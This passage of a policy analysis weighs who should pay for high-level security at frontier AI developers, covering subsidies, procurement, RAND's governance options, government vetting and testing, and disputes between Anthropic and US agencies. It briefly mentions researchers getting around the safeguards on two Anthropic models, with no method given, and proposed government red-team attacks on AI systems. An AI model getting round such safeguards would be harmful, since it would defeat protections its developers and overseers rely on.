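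That windfall would go to some very rich companies. If the government repaid five developers the $3 billion a year of new spending that the middle estimate gives for each, it would pay $15 billion a year, about four-fifths of what it spent protecting all its classified information in fiscal 2017.

A company that expects repayment also has less reason to look for a cheaper design or to start work before the money arrives. Unlike the rural telephone carriers, a leading AI developer could afford to start before then, but it might still wait if early spending did not qualify for repayment.

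The Treasury also can't easily compensate developers for lost speed, because it can check a builder's invoice but not a claim that security delayed an experiment by three weeks. In the earlier example of a race between two developers, a full refund of the money spent would lower the expected theft loss that justifies acting alone only from 12 points to 10, so a developer with an expected loss of 6 would still refuse. Public money alone would therefore be unlikely to get SL5 adopted in a close race, although it could make a mandate fairer and easier to pass.

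### The government pays as a customer

Under section 1513, a developer that wants to sell AI to the Pentagon must accept strict security. It can include some of the expense in its price, as other defence contractors do. No company has to take part, and the government pays for protection it directly needs.

Freshfields, a law firm, writes that defence suppliers that invested early in meeting the Pentagon's cybersecurity terms gained a competitive edge. It expects much the same to happen with AI.

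The Pentagon buys too little to pay for SL5. In 2025 it awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Even if a developer received the full amount every year and spent it all on security, the money would cover only 13% of the $1.5 billion annual cost of a small core. A developer can also decline the contract if it considers the rules too expensive, which gives officials a reason to keep the rules mild.

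Procurement could also miss the models that most need protection. Section 1513 covers systems that the Pentagon acquires and the components used to develop them. A developer could sell the Pentagon an older model and keep a stronger one for its own research. The executive order has a similar gap. In CNAS's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a set of expert comments on the order, James Sanders notes that the order applies only to models a company plans to release. Sanders thinks this could push developers towards using more of their models internally.

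### Help that companies cannot buy

A developer can't buy some kinds of protection. It can't search intelligence files on a job applicant, learn from a supplier which of its engineers a foreign service is trying to recruit, or legally hire a team with the NSA's tools to attack it.

Nevo proposes that the government provide all three. The NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would test important AI systems every quarter by attacking them with undisclosed software flaws, physical break-ins and deception. Some tests would start with an insider's login details, to see how much damage a disloyal employee could do. Two other agencies would design faster screening for staff, and intelligence agencies would report threats of AI theft or sabotage.

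Vetting is the most valuable of these services for a company with many foreign researchers. Khawam and Schnabel (2026) argue in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* that checks based on individual risk would let developers keep recruiting the world's best researchers while protecting national security. Nevo thinks such checks might require changes to employment law and points to the nuclear industry as a precedent.

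These services would cost the public little. Investigating 1,000 researchers at each of five developers would cost about $29 million, at $5,890 per person. Finding capable people to do the work is the harder problem. Nevo gives a large role to the government's cybersecurity agency, but CNAS reports that the agency has lost about a third of its staff since 2025 and faces a proposed budget cut of $707 million. Giving AI researchers priority for vetting would also make other applicants wait longer, unless the government hired more investigators.

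Developers also have reasons to hesitate over government testing. Testers would learn exactly how to break into the developers' systems, and intelligence agencies might want to keep some of the flaws secret for their own use. An agreement could require testers to tell the developer about every weakness they find, and the developer would then have to pay for the repairs.

### Public money with conditions

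Nevo's national sprint combines several of these ideas. The White House would coordinate many agencies over two to three years. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, would fund methods for rewriting insecure software and for proving mathematically that code does what it should. Public money would also support tamper-resistant chips, and the Commerce Department would trace where AI hardware and software come from.

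Taxpayers have an especially good reason to fund this kind of research. A method for checking software can protect every developer, but a company that funded it alone would pay the whole cost and get only part of the benefit. The government can also fund the research without favoring one developer over another.

The government-owned data centres in Nevo's plan are more contentious. Private partners would help run them, as they do at the Energy Department's national laboratories. If the government charged rent that covered its costs, developers would eventually pay for the buildings, and the Treasury would mainly bear the risk that developers didn't rent them. If the rent was lower, taxpayers would subsidise the tenants' research as well as their security. Nevo leaves open whether companies would have to adopt the new protections, receive incentives to do so or choose for themselves.

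Congress could also share the cost of upgrading private data centres. In the middle case, hardening the imagined developer's buildings would cost $5.5 billion. If Congress covered 75% of that, the Treasury would pay $4.1 billion and the developer $1.4 billion. The developer would still pay $25 million for an unnecessary $100 million feature, so it would have some reason to object. The grant could also require the developer to accept government inspections and have SL5 working by a set date.

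If the government took shares in return, as it did with Intel, taxpayers would get part of any profit. But a government that owned part of one developer while regulating all of them would have a conflict of interest. Its shares would probably gain value when the company released models quickly, while its security rules would slow those releases. A Senate defence panel already wants limits on the Pentagon's direct investments, a board to oversee them and regular briefings (Williams, 2026, *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies*).

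### How RAND rates the options

Mitch and colleagues compare four ways of governing AI security, drawing on 17 interviews and the rules in other industries. RAND rates how well each approach minimises the burden on industry. The table reverses that rating, so "high" means a heavy burden. The last column is inferred from the design of each approach and is not a RAND rating.

| Approach | Security | Compliance | Burden on industry | Who would pay first |
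|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by government | High | High | High | Developers |
| Authorisation to sell to federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium | Developers, with some recovered through contracts |
| Certification by an industry body | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low | Developers that join |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low | Developers, and agencies for their services |

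The first approach needs a new law. An institute in the Commerce Department would inspect developers, test their defences and receive quarterly risk reports. It could fine developers or suspend their operations. The second approach would extend the government's approval system for cloud services to AI, with stricter rules for more sensitive uses. The third would be run by an industry consortium, which could publicly withdraw a member's certificate.

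Only the first option earns a high rating for security, because it covers every high-risk developer and can be designed to stop state attackers. These ratings are expert judgements, not measurements, and they depend on good inspection. Most of the Pentagon's suppliers escaped such inspection for years. The suspension of CMMC also shows that the government may abandon enforcement once companies complain about the cost. Some public funding could make a mandate more likely to last.

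RAND suggests that strict government rules may be justified if frontier AI could eventually cause catastrophic harm, and that lighter arrangements may be enough if the danger is more modest, but it does not choose between them. How serious the danger is also affects who should pay. If theft would mainly damage a developer's business, taxpayers have little reason to pay to prevent it. The case for public money gets stronger as more of the harm falls on other people.

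### What dependence on Washington could cost

A developer that relied on the government for vetting, encryption devices or a secure building would give officials new ways to pressure it. Anthropic's experience in 2026 suggests this risk is real.

Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk under two different laws, which can exclude its products from military contracts. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but in September an appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability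 to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

The Pentagon's concern is reasonable, since a military that depends on a model doesn't want the supplier to be able to change the model's behaviour during a war. But the dispute makes procurement a poor way to fund security across the industry, because the government can exclude a leading developer over an unrelated disagreement. Caleb Withers of CNAS notes that developers will keep such penalties in mind even when a government programme is officially voluntary.

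The government can also use export controls to put pressure on developers. On 12 June 2026, after researchers found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, the Commerce Department told the company that it needed an export licence to share the models with foreigners. Mills reports that this included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from the rest quickly enough, so it switched both models off for everyone.

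*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that the models were unavailable for 18 days. Anthropic was earning roughly $127 million a day that quarter. If it lost a tenth of its sales over those days, the episode cost it about $230 million, more than a year of hardening the buildings for a small core would cost. Anthropic was not using a government facility or relying on government vetting then, so refusing public help would not have protected it. Accepting help would, however, give officials more to withdraw.

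Congress could limit that power by law. Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order restricting a dangerous model would expire after 45 or 90 days unless officials renewed or replaced it. The government would have to justify the order at a hearing, and the developer could then challenge it in court. A law funding security could include similar protection, so that officials could not cut off vetting or close a secure data centre over an unrelated dispute.

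A developer with close ties to the government could also lose customers abroad. Daniel Remler of CNAS worries that giving the NSA a central role in assessing models may send the wrong message to allies thinking of adopting American technology. A foreign bank might also be wary of a model trained in a US government building.

### Who bears the cost in the end

A developer that pays for security can often pass the cost on to its customers or investors. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic sells about $68 billion a year. A developer of that size could recover $3 billion of new security spending by raising prices 4.4%, provided no customers left. If competition from cheaper foreign models held the increase to 1.5%, customers would pay about $1 billion and investors the other $2 billion.

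A mandate would make it easier for developers to pass the cost on to customers, because their American rivals would have the same expense. If one developer adopted SL5 alone, its investors would probably bear most of the cost. Investors who bought shares after a mandate became likely might avoid much of the cost because they would have paid less, leaving earlier shareholders with the loss.

Taxpayers would contribute even without a subsidy. Companies can generally deduct security spending from their taxable profits, so at the federal rate of 21%, a profitable developer that spent $1 billion would eventually pay about $210 million less in tax. A developer making losses would have to wait for the benefit. Under a full subsidy, taxpayers would pay for nearly all the direct spending, and shareholders would keep any money the company had already planned to spend on security.

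Staff would bear some of the burden. The middle estimate includes a 10% raise to make up for the stricter conditions. If every leading developer had to impose them, researchers could not avoid them by joining a rival, and companies might offer a smaller raise. A foreign researcher who lost access to the best models could suffer lasting career damage, which none of the proposals discussed here would compensate.

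Customers would also bear part of the lost speed, because they would wait longer for better models.
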